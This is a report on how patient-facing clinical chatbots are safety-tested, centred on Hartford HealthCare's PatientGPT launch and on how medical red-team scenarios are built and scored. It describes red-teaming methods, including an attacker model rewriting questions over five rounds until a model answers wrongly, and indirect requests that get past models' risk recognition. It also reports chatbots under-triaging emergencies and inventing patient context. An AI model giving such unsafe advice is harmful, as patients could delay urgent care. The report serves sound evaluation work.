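# Safety testing of patient-facing clinical chatbots before full deployment: pilot sizes, red-team failure rates and scenario severity

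## Terms, and the stages of testing before a clinical chatbot reaches all patients

A patient-facing clinical chatbot is a conversational AI system that gives patients health information, guidance or triage (sorting people by how urgently they need care) without a clinician relaying each answer. By the spring of 2026, a small number of American hospitals had begun to offer such chatbots to their own patients. Developers and hospitals first test a chatbot on written cases, try to provoke it into giving dangerous advice, and have it talk to actors or AI models playing patients. Then they let a few real patients use it under supervision. They use the results of these tests to decide whether to offer it to all patients.

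### What these chatbots do

Answering general health questions is the simplest function. Many chatbots also read the medical record. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Emmie, the chatbot of the medical-record company Epic, lets patients ask about results and trends in their own chart, and that at Sutter Health in California it can suggest booking a visit when a patient asks about wellness or medical history. Taking a history is harder because the chatbot has to work out what to ask. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant from the company Verily that questions patients about their symptoms and then recommends immediate medical care, a non-urgent appointment, or self-care at home. PatientGPT, which Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched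 in 2026, combines all these functions.

Most of the danger lies in advice about how urgently to seek care. A muddled explanation of a cholesterol result can usually be corrected at the next appointment, but a patient wrongly told to stay at home sometimes needs care before then.

People put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, calls these "everything chatbots". They are built for fluency on any topic and tend to answer even when caution or refusal would be safer. A hospital's chatbot has a narrower job. It can draw on the patient's record and direct the patient to a nearby clinic, and the hospital carries more of the liability if the advice is bad. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that this link to care makes it "structurally safer". That is plausible, but the link helps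 only if the chatbot recognises that the patient needs care, and not if it mistakes an emergency for a stomach bug.

Other tools are built for clinicians. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that summarises records, looks up information and drafts notes for doctors at a European university hospital. Its output goes to a doctor, who can discard it before it reaches the patient. Some designs fall in between. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the AI interviews the patient, but an overseeing physician reviews and edits the message containing the advice. Only the interview meets the definition above, because the AI's advice reaches the patient through the physician.

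### Failure, harm and severity

An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. A young woman with type 1 diabetes writes to her hospital's chatbot one evening. She has been thirsty all day, has vomited twice and has a stomach ache. She is in the early stage of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat instead of sugar and acids build up in the blood. Without treatment she could die, so she needs to go to an emergency department that night. The chatbot says she may have a stomach infection, recommends fluids, and tells her to see her doctor in two days if she is no better.

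That answer is a failure, meaning an output that breaks a stated safety criterion, whether or not it injures anyone. The criterion here might be that the chatbot must tell a vomiting patient with type 1 diabetes that she needs care the same day. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), a paper on ordinary software, uses a similar definition, in which a program fails on an input when its output breaks the specification for that input. Failures can't be counted without a specification. For a clinical chatbot, the specification has to come from clinicians, and they disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each test case to five physicians, who judged its urgency without seeing the chatbot's answer. The most common judgement became the reference answer, and ties went to the higher level of urgency. When the researchers settled ties the other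 way, they counted somewhat fewer urgent cases as missed in the same chatbot answers.

Harm is the injury or delayed care that a patient suffers as a result of a failure. The young woman suffers harm if she waits and ends up in intensive care, but not if her sister, a nurse, reads the conversation and drives her to hospital at once. The failure is the same in both cases. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which the tool underestimated the severity of a fair number of cases, yet researchers who reviewed the critical assessments individually found no patient whose safety it had compromised. A count of harms can therefore look reassuring even when failures are common, because many failures are caught by relatives or doctors, or happen by luck to cause no harm.

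Severity is how bad the outcome could be if the chatbot fails in a given scenario. It depends on the scenario rather than the chatbot's answer, so testers can grade it before running the test. Untreated ketoacidosis is near the top of any severity scale, and a question about which hay fever tablet causes less drowsiness is near the bottom.

The young woman's chatbot also made an under-triage error, advising less urgent care than the case needed. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed, as when a chatbot sends someone with ordinary hay fever to the emergency department. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, point out that over-triage can also harm patients, since it uses up limited resources and may delay treatment for people who urgently need it. Testers have to report both errors because it is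 easy to eliminate either one by increasing the other. For example, a chatbot could avoid all under-triage by telling every user to call an ambulance.

### From written cases to open access

No rule sets the order of testing, and developers merge or skip stages. Testing usually starts in settings where mistakes can't hurt anyone, and real patients are involved late. Several stages use an AI judge, which is an AI model that flags or scores failures in conversations.

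| Stage | Who talks to the chatbot | Who checks the answers | Question the stage can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | A tester entering written cases | Clinicians, through a reference answer | Does it choose the right urgency when it has the facts? |
| Red-teaming | People or AI models trying to make it fail | Clinicians, sometimes AI judges | In what ways can it fail? |
| Simulated patients | Actors or AI models playing patients | Independent physicians or AI judges | Does it draw out the facts it needs? |
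| Supervised pilot | A limited group of real patients | Clinicians, often for every conversation | Does it work with real people in a real clinic? |
| Staged release | Successively larger groups of patients | Clinicians for a sample, AI judges for more | Does it hold up with more varied users and thinner review? |
| Full deployment | Any eligible patient | Sampled review, AI judges, complaints, health records | How do patients fare, and which rare failures occur? |

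A vignette is a short written patient case with a reference answer that clinicians have agreed on. Vignettes are cheap, repeatable and allow a fair comparison between two chatbots, but they are tidier than a real patient's account. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, note that clinicians mostly write them after the fact, knowing the diagnosis and test results, so the text contains things a patient at home would not know. A vignette of the ketoacidosis case would probably mention the diabetes, the thirst and the missed insulin in one paragraph. If the chatbot asks for something the vignette leaves out, the tester must improvise, and clinicians do this differently from laypeople.

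Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make the chatbot fail. A red team might have the young woman insist that her flatmate had the same illness last week, or mention only in passing that her insulin ran out. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, clinicians, medical and engineering students and technical professionals tested several versions of ChatGPT with clinical cases and sorted the bad answers into problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Medically trained reviewers then rechecked the exchanges. The usual summary figure is the red-team failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of scenarios, responses or conversations tried. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome significantly, and a team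 that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

A simulated patient is a person or an AI model that plays a patient in a test conversation. Unlike with a vignette, the chatbot has to ask for the information it needs. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, an AI model received the full case but revealed details only in response to the chatbot's questions; a simulated version of the young woman might complain of stomach ache but not mention insulin until asked. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) varies the patient's language and behaviour as well as the medical history. Checking so many conversations by hand is slow, so *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test framework from Amazon, uses a jury of AI judges that follow scoring instructions developed with clinicians. These simulations don't fully reproduce real patients, who leave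 things out, choose unexpected words and change their story halfway through. Any mistake in the underlying case also carries over into the simulated conversation.

Users may also ignore the advice, even when it is correct. Kopka and Feufel therefore add a step between the vignettes and the clinic that measures what users decide about seeking care while using the tool.

A pilot is a limited release to real patients, usually with clinicians reviewing the conversations. Supervision was unusually close in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), in which patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with Google's AMIE system in the days before an urgent care appointment. A physician, whom the patient could not see during the chat, followed every conversation live by screen-sharing. The physician had to interrupt if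 there was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the interaction seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The trial also included only patients whom the practice's triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. These precautions are sensible for a first trial, but they mean that the young woman with ketoacidosis would not have reached the chatbot if the staff had recognised her condition.

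Staged release widens access in steps. Palmer reports that Sutter began with a small test group and that Reid Health, which serves Indiana and Ohio, began with some of its own employees. As the groups grow, clinicians can no longer read every conversation, so they read a sample and rely on AI judges or complaints to catch errors in the rest. Complaints are a weak substitute because a patient who has received bad advice may not know it. Even clinicians, who have some reason to notice errors, may not report much. When the hospital in Yuksel's study opened its assistant to all clinicians after a one-month pilot, they sent in less feedback than the pilot doctors had.

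Full deployment opens the chatbot to every eligible patient, and some questions can't be answered until large numbers of people use it. Patwardhan and colleagues say later studies with real users should, among other things, measure clinical outcomes and use of health services, and compare chatbots with existing triage. Kopka and Feufel want three-phase clinical trials modelled on drug testing. The hospitals that launched chatbots in early 2026 did not wait for such evidence, and it was still largely unknown at the time whether their chatbots benefited patients.

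### Searching for failures and sampling ordinary use

These stages mix two kinds of testing that software engineers have long kept separate, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures where experience suggests they are likely, so that someone can repair them. In operational testing, the tester gives the program the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and records the failures that occur. Debug testing may find many faults that would almost never have affected a user, so the number found gives no defensible estimate of the program's reliability. Operational testing does give such an estimate, provided that the mix of inputs matches later use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets the same condition for predicting an AI model's behaviour in deployment from its test results.

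Red-teaming is debug testing, and a pilot is close to operational testing. Red-teaming therefore covers many dangerous situations, but not in the proportions found in real use, while a pilot at least roughly matches those proportions but includes few dangerous situations. The central difficulty in judging whether a clinical chatbot is safe is that neither method alone links how often the chatbot fails in a type of scenario to that scenario's exposure share, the fraction of real conversations that belong to it.

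A pilot's tendency to miss rare failures would matter less in much ordinary software. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first, and Frankl and colleagues treat these as the most important, explicitly leaving aside the consequences of a failure. Medical testing has to consider those consequences, because missing ketoacidosis once may be worse than giving a thousand clumsy answers about hay fever. Ketoacidosis accounts for a small share of what patients write about, so a pilot can run for weeks without a single failure and still give the hospital almost no information about such cases. The rule of three, a simple formula, quantifies this problem.

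Seidel and colleagues grouped real assessments from Germany's medical on-call service by similarity, built one representative case for each group, and weighted it by the group's size. They normally dropped very small groups but kept those made up entirely of emergencies, because a simple random sample can miss rare but medically critical conditions. When a chatbot fails a case, the case's weight gives an estimate of how many callers that failure represents. However, the weights are based on people who contacted a German urgent care service, and users of an American hospital's chatbot may have a different mix of complaints.

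A hospital can learn that mix only by letting its patients use the chatbot. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine described this to Palmer as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people can't know where the failure points are without deploying the chatbot, but they don't want to deploy it until they know it will do no harm.

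## One hospital's launch: PatientGPT at Hartford HealthCare

In the spring of 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a health system with more than 500 sites in and around Connecticut, expanded access to its chatbot PatientGPT from a small test group to tens of thousands of patients within weeks. Its safety evidence came mainly from a red-team study, which had found a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios, and a pilot of about 400 conversations, which had revealed no safety problems, according to the company that built the chatbot. Several outside researchers doubted that this was enough.

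### How PatientGPT works

K Health, a New York clinical AI company, developed PatientGPT. Hartford HealthCare (2026) disclosed in the launch announcement that it owns a stake in K Health. Most public information about PatientGPT's safety therefore comes from two organisations that gain if it succeeds.

Patients reach the chatbot through Hartford's patient portal. Because they are already logged in, it can use their medical history, medications and past visits without asking them to upload anything. It explains lab results, checks for possible drug interactions, and helps patients book a visit. It also writes a summary of the conversation that the patient can send to a doctor.

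Palmer describes two modes of PatientGPT. The first handles general medical questions, drawing on a large knowledge base and sometimes adding information about the patient. If someone who takes the weight-loss drug Mounjaro asks about gut pain, for example, the answer refers to the prescription. When patients start asking about their own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in Hartford's early testing, the chatbot switches to a medical intake mode. It still holds a conversation, but its questions come partly from flowcharts in which the same answer always leads to the same next step, and its tone becomes noticeably brusque. Once it has enough information, it directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, Hartford's round-the-clock telehealth service or a primary care provider. If it classifies the patient as needing urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions.

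The flowcharts make part of the chatbot's behaviour predictable, and the refusal stops a frightened patient from arguing it into a more comforting answer. But both protections start only after the chatbot has recognised that someone is describing symptoms, and the Mounjaro example shows how hard it can be to tell symptoms from a general question about a medicine. Gut pain is a common side effect of the drug, but severe pain can also be a sign of pancreatitis, a rare and dangerous complication. The young woman with ketoacidosis might ask whether insulin causes nausea, which also looks like a general question. A tester would need to count misclassified messages separately from wrong advice given after the chatbot has recognised symptoms.

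Hartford says in Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT* that the chatbot does not diagnose conditions, prescribe treatments or operate autonomously. The claim about autonomy is hard to reconcile with the intake mode, in which the chatbot itself tells patients where to seek care. Hartford's announcement adds that PatientGPT hands over to human clinicians whenever ambiguity or risk persists, but this helps only when the chatbot detects the ambiguity.

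### The red-team study

Hartford published its first red-teaming analysis as a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Palmer reports that, besides the 8.5% failure rate, the study found three types of error: under-triaging urgent symptoms, misdirecting the escalation of care, and hallucinating clinical context.

The error in the ketoacidosis case was under-triage. Misdirected escalation might mean that the chatbot detects that the young woman needs help but books a video visit when she needs blood tests and a drip. Hallucinated context is an invented fact about the patient, such as that she took her insulin this morning. This could cause the other two errors, since a patient who has taken her insulin looks less likely to have ketoacidosis. Patients may also find it hard to catch, because they know the chatbot reads their records and may assume the detail came from there.

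The 8.5% failure rate is difficult to interpret because, according to Palmer, the study did not specify which scenarios counted as "high-risk". The rate would be alarming if they were textbook heart attacks, which any medical chatbot should recognise, but might be respectable if they were cases in which the patient hid the one symptom that mattered. Adam Rodman, an internist and clinical reasoning researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Palmer that such a rate isn't abnormal in true red-teaming, and that a very low rate would mean the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

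Palmer's article also leaves out how many scenarios there were, what counted as a failure and who did the scoring. The same percentage could come from 17 failures in 200 attempts or 170 in 2,000, and chance would affect the smaller test's result much more.

Laurah Turner expected the failure rate to change at full scale. She told Palmer that real patients are "messier, less predictable, less likely to escalate appropriately on their own." This could make PatientGPT fail more often in dangerous situations than it did in the study. Its failure rate over all conversations could still be far below 8.5%, because most patients don't bring it an emergency.

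### The pilot

In March 2026, Hartford opened a beta version to a limited number of adult patients in Connecticut. A clinician monitored every conversation. Palmer does not report whether the clinicians followed the conversations live, as the physicians in the AMIE trial did, or read them afterwards. A clinician who reads a conversation afterwards may not reach the patient before they act on bad advice.

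Ran Shaul, K Health's co-founder and chief product officer, told Palmer that there were no apparent safety issues in the pilot's 400 conversations. "We think we passed the test," he said. AI researchers questioned whether 400 conversations could capture the risks in the wide variety of cases the chatbot would handle after a broader release. As a rough illustration, if a third of the conversations entered the intake mode, as in early testing, only about 130 concerned a patient's own symptoms, and probably few of those were emergencies.

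Cheney (2026), in *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?*, quotes Padmanabhan Premkumar, president of Hartford HealthCare Medical Group, as saying that Hartford analysed 200 patient interactions to test the chatbot's quality and safety. Premkumar also mentioned two studies overseen by institutional review boards, the committees that protect research participants. He didn't explain how the 200 interactions relate to the 400 conversations. They may be a sample from the same pilot or may come from an earlier test. If clinicians scored only 200 conversations against set criteria and monitored the rest more loosely, there is less evidence for "no apparent safety issues" than if they had scored all 400.

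### Rollout and monitoring

Hartford began the wider launch in the week of 13 April, offering PatientGPT to tens of thousands of its established patients. "This is not an incubation," Shaul told Palmer. He expected some issues, but thought they would be "very limited" and that the company would catch them quickly.

It's less clear how fast patients took it up. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* describes the programme as still in its pilot phase, with nearly 400 conversations so far. That conflicts with Palmer's account of the April launch. The association took its quotations from an interview that Hartford's chief executive, Jeffrey Flaks, gave to another outlet, so its number may be out of date.

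For the period after the launch, Shaul described a monitoring plan with several layers:

- Clinicians review a random set of about 20 conversations a day.
- A separate AI agent, an AI judge in the terms used above, reviews every conversation around the clock.
- Hartford studies each batch of about 1,000 new conversations.
- Hartford's AI governance board receives a report for every 500 to 1,000 conversations.

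Premkumar told Cheney that Hartford's governance of AI tools covers clinical, legal, compliance, IT, quality, safety and cybersecurity questions. According to the launch announcement, review agents also check the chatbot's responses against clinical guidance loaded in advance. These agents may be the same as Shaul's AI judge. If so, the judge can catch departures from the guidance but may miss errors the guidance doesn't cover.

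On a busy day, only the AI judge would review most conversations. Turner asked how the hospital would learn of harm to a patient whom the chatbot had under-triaged if the judge hadn't flagged the conversation and no clinician had reviewed it. She also asked whether patients could report problems. Palmer's article includes no reply from Hartford to these questions. They matter because Hartford may not connect the chat with a later emergency visit if the young woman with ketoacidosis goes to another hospital the next day.

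### The case for launching, and the doubts

The hospital and the company defend the launch mainly by comparing PatientGPT with what patients would otherwise do. Premkumar acknowledged to Palmer that using AI for clinical tasks carries risk, but said patients already face risks in today's health care system. He thought it better for them to connect to a system they trust "rather than a random chatbot." Allon Bloch, K Health's chief executive, makes a similar argument in Newsweek's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*. Bloch said that doctors make mistakes too, and that the outcome could be "way worse" if patients have no good medical information or put off seeing a doctor because of long waits.

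A chatbot with some dangerous failures could still leave patients better off than they are now. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day. American patients often wait about a month to see a doctor, according to a 2025 report that Newsweek cites. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, called the hospital chatbots a "net positive" because they help people after urgent care closes in the evening and before the clinic opens the next morning. He added that the tools make errors and that hospitals have to work out how to monitor them.

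Neither of Hartford's tests, as Palmer describes them, measures whether patients are better off. That would require comparing them with similar people who asked ChatGPT, phoned a nurse or waited. In a study whose senior author was Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, missed high-risk emergencies when researchers used it for triage. This supports the claim that commercial chatbots are dangerous for triage, but it doesn't show that a hospital's chatbot is safer. Some of PatientGPT's users would otherwise have called their doctor's office, which is harder to improve on than ChatGPT.

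Rodman was cautious about chatbots' access to medical records, the advantage that hospitals stress most. He called it "a tempting idea" and believed AI models would eventually take the right context from records and use it to make better decisions, but said "we're not there yet." He also warned against judging a chatbot that answers clinical questions on its own by its average performance, because it might work 95% of the time and fail in the extreme cases when patients need it most.

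Nadkarni told Palmer that health systems need to offer such chatbots, whether they buy or build them. He expected that things would probably go wrong, but thought rigorous testing would at least help a hospital learn where. He thought safety testing should come first, followed by tests of efficacy and then randomised controlled trials. Hartford launched after the first step. On liability, he doubted that a hospital that puts its own brand on the advice benefits from the same regulatory vagueness as the makers of commercial chatbots.

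Ajay Kumar, Hartford's chief clinical officer, told Newsweek that he was confident in the chatbot because of established research protocols and a multidisciplinary governance structure, and that he had recommended it to his own family. Suchi Saria, who studies computer science and health policy at Johns Hopkins University, wanted patient-facing AI to meet the same standard as any other clinical tool, which she said does not always happen today. Her main concern is how quickly a hospital detects and corrects errors before they cause harm. Shaul would probably agree, since he also relies on catching problems early, so the dispute is largely about whether 20 human reviews a day and an AI judge can catch them early enough.

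### Smaller releases of Emmie

Epic's chatbot reached far fewer people at first. Sutter's initial test group had fewer than 100 members. Reid Health switched on a feature called Chart Aware for a small group of employees in early April 2026. The feature lets users ask questions about their own medical record. Reid planned to add explanations of radiology results and hoped to offer both features to all its patients by mid-June. "I don't really have any data," Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid's chief digital and innovation officer, told Palmer at the time.

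In these first releases, the chatbot did less than in PatientGPT's pilot, since it mostly explained information already in the record. The danger is that Emmie could falsely reassure patients, for example by making a worrying scan sound routine.

Epic relies heavily on automated testing before and after release. Trevor Berceau, its director of research and development, told Palmer that developers of traditional software could test a finite set of combinations and say they had tested everything, which is impossible with a chatbot. Epic therefore built a test suite that runs thousands of permutations and uses it to check Emmie's output daily, partly to guard against drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour that can make it less accurate. Its developers also red-team Emmie. Daily repetition is an advantage over a single red-team study, but thousands of variations on the same few situations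 may still miss one that nobody at Epic thought of. Neither Palmer nor Newsweek reports any failure rates from these tests.

### After April

PatientGPT spread to other hospitals over the summer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient GPT* (2026) advertised a May webinar with Bloch and Premkumar that would include insights from early users. It mentioned a direct effect on patient outcomes but gave no figures. In July, Pennic's *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (2026) reported that Novant Health was bringing the chatbot to patients in the Carolinas through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. In August, Atlantic Health (2026) announced a beta version in New Jersey, with a gradual expansion planned over the following months. In the same announcement, Shaul said that PatientGPT was live at several health systems and that clinical AI is useless until the people who rely on it know it is safe. The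 announcement contains no failure rate, pilot result or follow-up data from Hartford.

Even good results from Hartford would only partly apply to other hospitals. The chatbot's medical knowledge may be much the same in New Jersey, but sending a patient to the right place depends on which clinics are nearby, when they open and what they can treat. Each new hospital would have to test again whether the chatbot directs patients correctly.

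## How red-team scenarios are written, run and scored

A red-team failure rate such as Hartford's 8.5% depends on which dangers the testers pick, what cases they write around them, how they make the patient talk, when they end the conversation and how they judge the answers. A different choice at any of these steps can double or halve the rate for the same chatbot. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests of general-purpose AI models, because few hospitals have published the details of their own tests.

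### Choosing the hazards

A red team can base its scenarios on clinicians' experience and concerns, but this can miss kinds of accident that none of them has seen. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method from safety engineering. They listed 17 things a patient might do while a chatbot takes a medical history, such as mentioning an emergency or disputing the chatbot's summary. They then defined how the chatbot should respond and used a set of keywords to find ways each expected behaviour could go wrong. This produced 40 hazardous scenarios.

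In the ketoacidosis case, the chatbot is expected to tell the young woman to go to an emergency department that night. A tester using this method would ask what happens if the chatbot never tells her, tells her only after ten more questions, or sends her to a clinic that can't treat her. Each of these failures is a separate hazard and needs its own test.

Lim and colleagues ran 14 of their hazards in ten clinical settings, such as follow-up after cataract surgery, with five AI models playing the clinician. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,100 conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 69% of its conversations, and the worst, a small Llama model, passed 20%. Pass rates differed just as much between hazards. On average, the models passed 81% of the conversations that tested whether they would falsely claim to be human, but 18% of those with an emergency related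 to the condition under discussion. A red team testing only one of these two hazards would therefore have reported a failure rate of either 19% or 82% for the same five models, depending on which it chose.

Each hazard accounted for one fourteenth of the conversations. This equal split is a sensible default for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't reflect how often each hazard arises in a real clinic.

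### Writing the scenarios

Clinician workshops are the most familiar source of scenarios. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop where 80 participants, most from Stanford, worked in groups that each included at least one clinician and one technical expert. The organisers asked for difficult but realistic prompts and ruled out commands that nobody would use in medical care, such as telling the model to be a racist doctor. The groups wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later through GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 responses. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate. The rate was lowest for GPT-4 (16.5%) and highest for GPT-3.5 (25.8%).

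A hospital can learn little from that figure about a patient-facing chatbot. The participants mostly wrote as doctors who wanted a treatment plan, a summary of a note or a list of billing codes, and fewer than a fifth of the prompts concerned communication with patients. "Inappropriate" also covered much more than danger to patients, and reviewers marked only 71 responses (4.7% of the total) as unsafe.

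The workshop's most useful lesson for scenario writers is that models can miss a risk in an indirect request even if they recognize it when asked directly. The models said no when asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but when asked to draft a letter containing a diagnosis for someone to leave in an office lobby, they drafted it without a warning. Patients often make indirect requests. The young woman with ketoacidosis could ask whether her symptoms are dangerous, but she could also ask what to drink to settle her stomach before work tomorrow. In the second case, she assumes she will be well enough to work. A red team that writes only direct questions will probably record fewer failures.

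Some workshops produce no failure rate. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, gave 46 participants about two hours to find realistic clinical prompts that led to harmful answers. They found 32. The organisers collected only the failures, so the share of attempts that failed is unknown. When they reran all the prompts two to four months later, many no longer caused a failure, in some cases even on the model that had originally failed. Such a list is still useful to developers who want to fix failures, but it goes out of date quickly.

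Scenarios can also come from questions that patients type. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) took 222 questions from search-engine suggestions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They kept only questions that asked for advice rather than general knowledge, because patients might act on the answers. They put the questions to four public chatbots in late 2024 and collected 888 responses. Physicians rated a response problematic if it was worse than a board-certified physician would write. Claude had the lowest rate of problematic responses (21.6%) and Llama the highest (43.2%).

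Nobody designed these questions to trip up a chatbot, yet the failure rates were at least as high as in the Stanford workshop, where experts tried to write hard ones. The two studies used different models and standards, so their rates don't show that ordinary questions are harder. An answer could count as problematic because it was badly written or left out something important. When Draelos and colleagues counted only unsafe answers, meaning those that could harm a patient who followed them, the rates fell to between 5% and 13.5%. Claude gave more than four times as many problematic answers as unsafe ones.

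Software can also generate scenarios by altering existing ones. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DAS, in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites a medical question to make another answer it wrongly. The test started with multiple-choice exam questions that the tested model had answered correctly. The attacking model then changed the question, read the new answer and tried again, for up to five rounds. The tested model eventually answered wrongly in 94% of cases. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. On a set of open-ended health cases, the six best models all had failure rates above 70%.

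These percentages are so high partly because the attacker gets several attempts and needs only one success. If each rewritten question independently had a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer in five rounds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The study's results show a similar effect. The most effective single type of change succeeded in 60% of cases on average, while a persistent attacker eventually got a wrong answer in 94%. The 94% is therefore not the chance that a patient's next question will get a wrong answer.

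Some of the changes, such as adding an irrelevant story, resemble what patients do, but others don't, such as reversing an exam question so that it asks which treatment is not suitable. The same doubt applies to many tests that alter medical questions to see whether a model's answers stay correct. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a topic, and it examines whether such tests are clinically plausible. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking clinicians to remove implausible cases before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because clinicians who do this afterwards will be tempted to remove the cases it failed.

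The workshop and patient-question rates are now mostly of historical interest because they come from 2023 and 2024 models. DAS tested somewhat newer ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The most recent models in any of these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the test of difficult patients, and newer models had overtaken them by late 2026.

### Deciding how the patient behaves

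Many patients who sincerely want help are confused, contradict themselves or play down their symptoms. CPB-Bench, introduced in *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026), contains 692 dialogues from real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese. In each dialogue, the patient contradicts themselves, states something medically false, diagnoses themselves or resists the doctor's advice. Each AI model read a dialogue up to that moment and wrote the doctor's next reply. A reply failed if, for instance, it relied on one of two contradictory statements without trying to find out which was true.

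The recent models rarely failed. GPT-5 did so in two of the 692 dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten, while a small Llama model failed in 68. The researchers had also come across a patient who said his diabetes was under control and then gave a dangerously high blood sugar of 800. They made 50 similar cases by inserting abnormal measurements into real dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to question or address the patient's mistaken belief in nine of them, a failure rate of 18%, compared with 1.4% in the dialogues where the difficulties occurred naturally.

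The lower figure is closer to what happens when patients are difficult in ordinary ways, but it is not a rate for all patients, because every dialogue contained a difficulty. The higher figure shows a specific weakness that matters a great deal for patients with ketoacidosis, who may well report an alarming glucose reading and add that they are sure it's fine.

Red teams also need to include patients who show none of the difficult behaviours. Li and colleagues tried to fix the models by instructing them to avoid the four errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of failures flagged by an AI judge fell from 14 to five. But in 352 dialogues with such patients, the number of unnecessary corrections rose from zero to 23. A red team that used only difficult patients would have recorded a clear improvement and missed that the chatbot had begun correcting people who had said nothing wrong.

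A chatbot's accuracy can depend on how patients describe the same medical facts. The simulator in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* builds patients from real health records and varies how they speak. A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for their nerves, while a more proficient one would say they take 20 milligrams of fluoxetine a day. In 500 simulated conversations, the researchers tested a chatbot that helps choose an antidepressant and has to match what patients say to standard medical terms. It picked the right term first 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy, but only 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. Testing only with proficient patients would have greatly overstated the chatbot's reliability.

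Malicious users, who deliberately seek harmful answers, are a separate security problem, and testers should report failures with them separately from failures with patients.

Simulated patients can introduce errors into a test. When the antidepressant simulator played a distracted patient, an AI judge found that 10% of the medical facts the simulator mentioned were not in the patient's file. A chatbot that responds sensibly to an invented symptom may look as if it has misunderstood the case. The simulator and the chatbot also ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so they could share weaknesses. For example, the simulator might never use a phrase that the chatbot would misinterpret.

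Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of conversations, each with one real consultation and one involving a simulated patient, without saying which was which. In three of the four pairs, most people chose the simulation as the more realistic. An impression of realism is therefore poor evidence that a simulated patient behaves like a real one, and the antidepressant simulator's developers still had to test it against real patients.

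### One reply or a whole conversation

Draelos and colleagues scored one answer to each question. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history when the answer depended on it. For example, when asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave advice without checking that it was a penny and not a button battery, which looks similar and can kill. With rare exceptions, the chatbots answered at once. A chatbot could still ask in its next message, but a worried parent may not write again.

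Li and colleagues tested whether longer conversations help models correct their mistakes. In the 189 cases where a model's first reply had failed, they let an AI patient continue the conversation. The models corrected their mistake in only four. The AI patients were not trying to point out the errors. Real patients might do so more often, but most don't know enough medicine to notice them.

A long conversation also gives the chatbot more chances to make a mistake. A chatbot might correctly tell the young woman to go to hospital, then back down when she says she has no car. A test that ends after the first reply would record a pass. If the testers keep going until the chatbot fails, as in DAS, allowing more turns can only raise the failure rate, so they should set the maximum number of turns in advance and report it.

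The largest test of whole conversations is *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, in which 6,234 American clinicians, nearly all nurses, tested a voice agent called Polaris in more than 307,000 calls. The agent educated patients, followed up on their care and handled administrative tasks, but did not diagnose. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in Polaris 3.0. Over successive versions, wrong advice with the potential for minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. Wrong advice with the potential for severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero.

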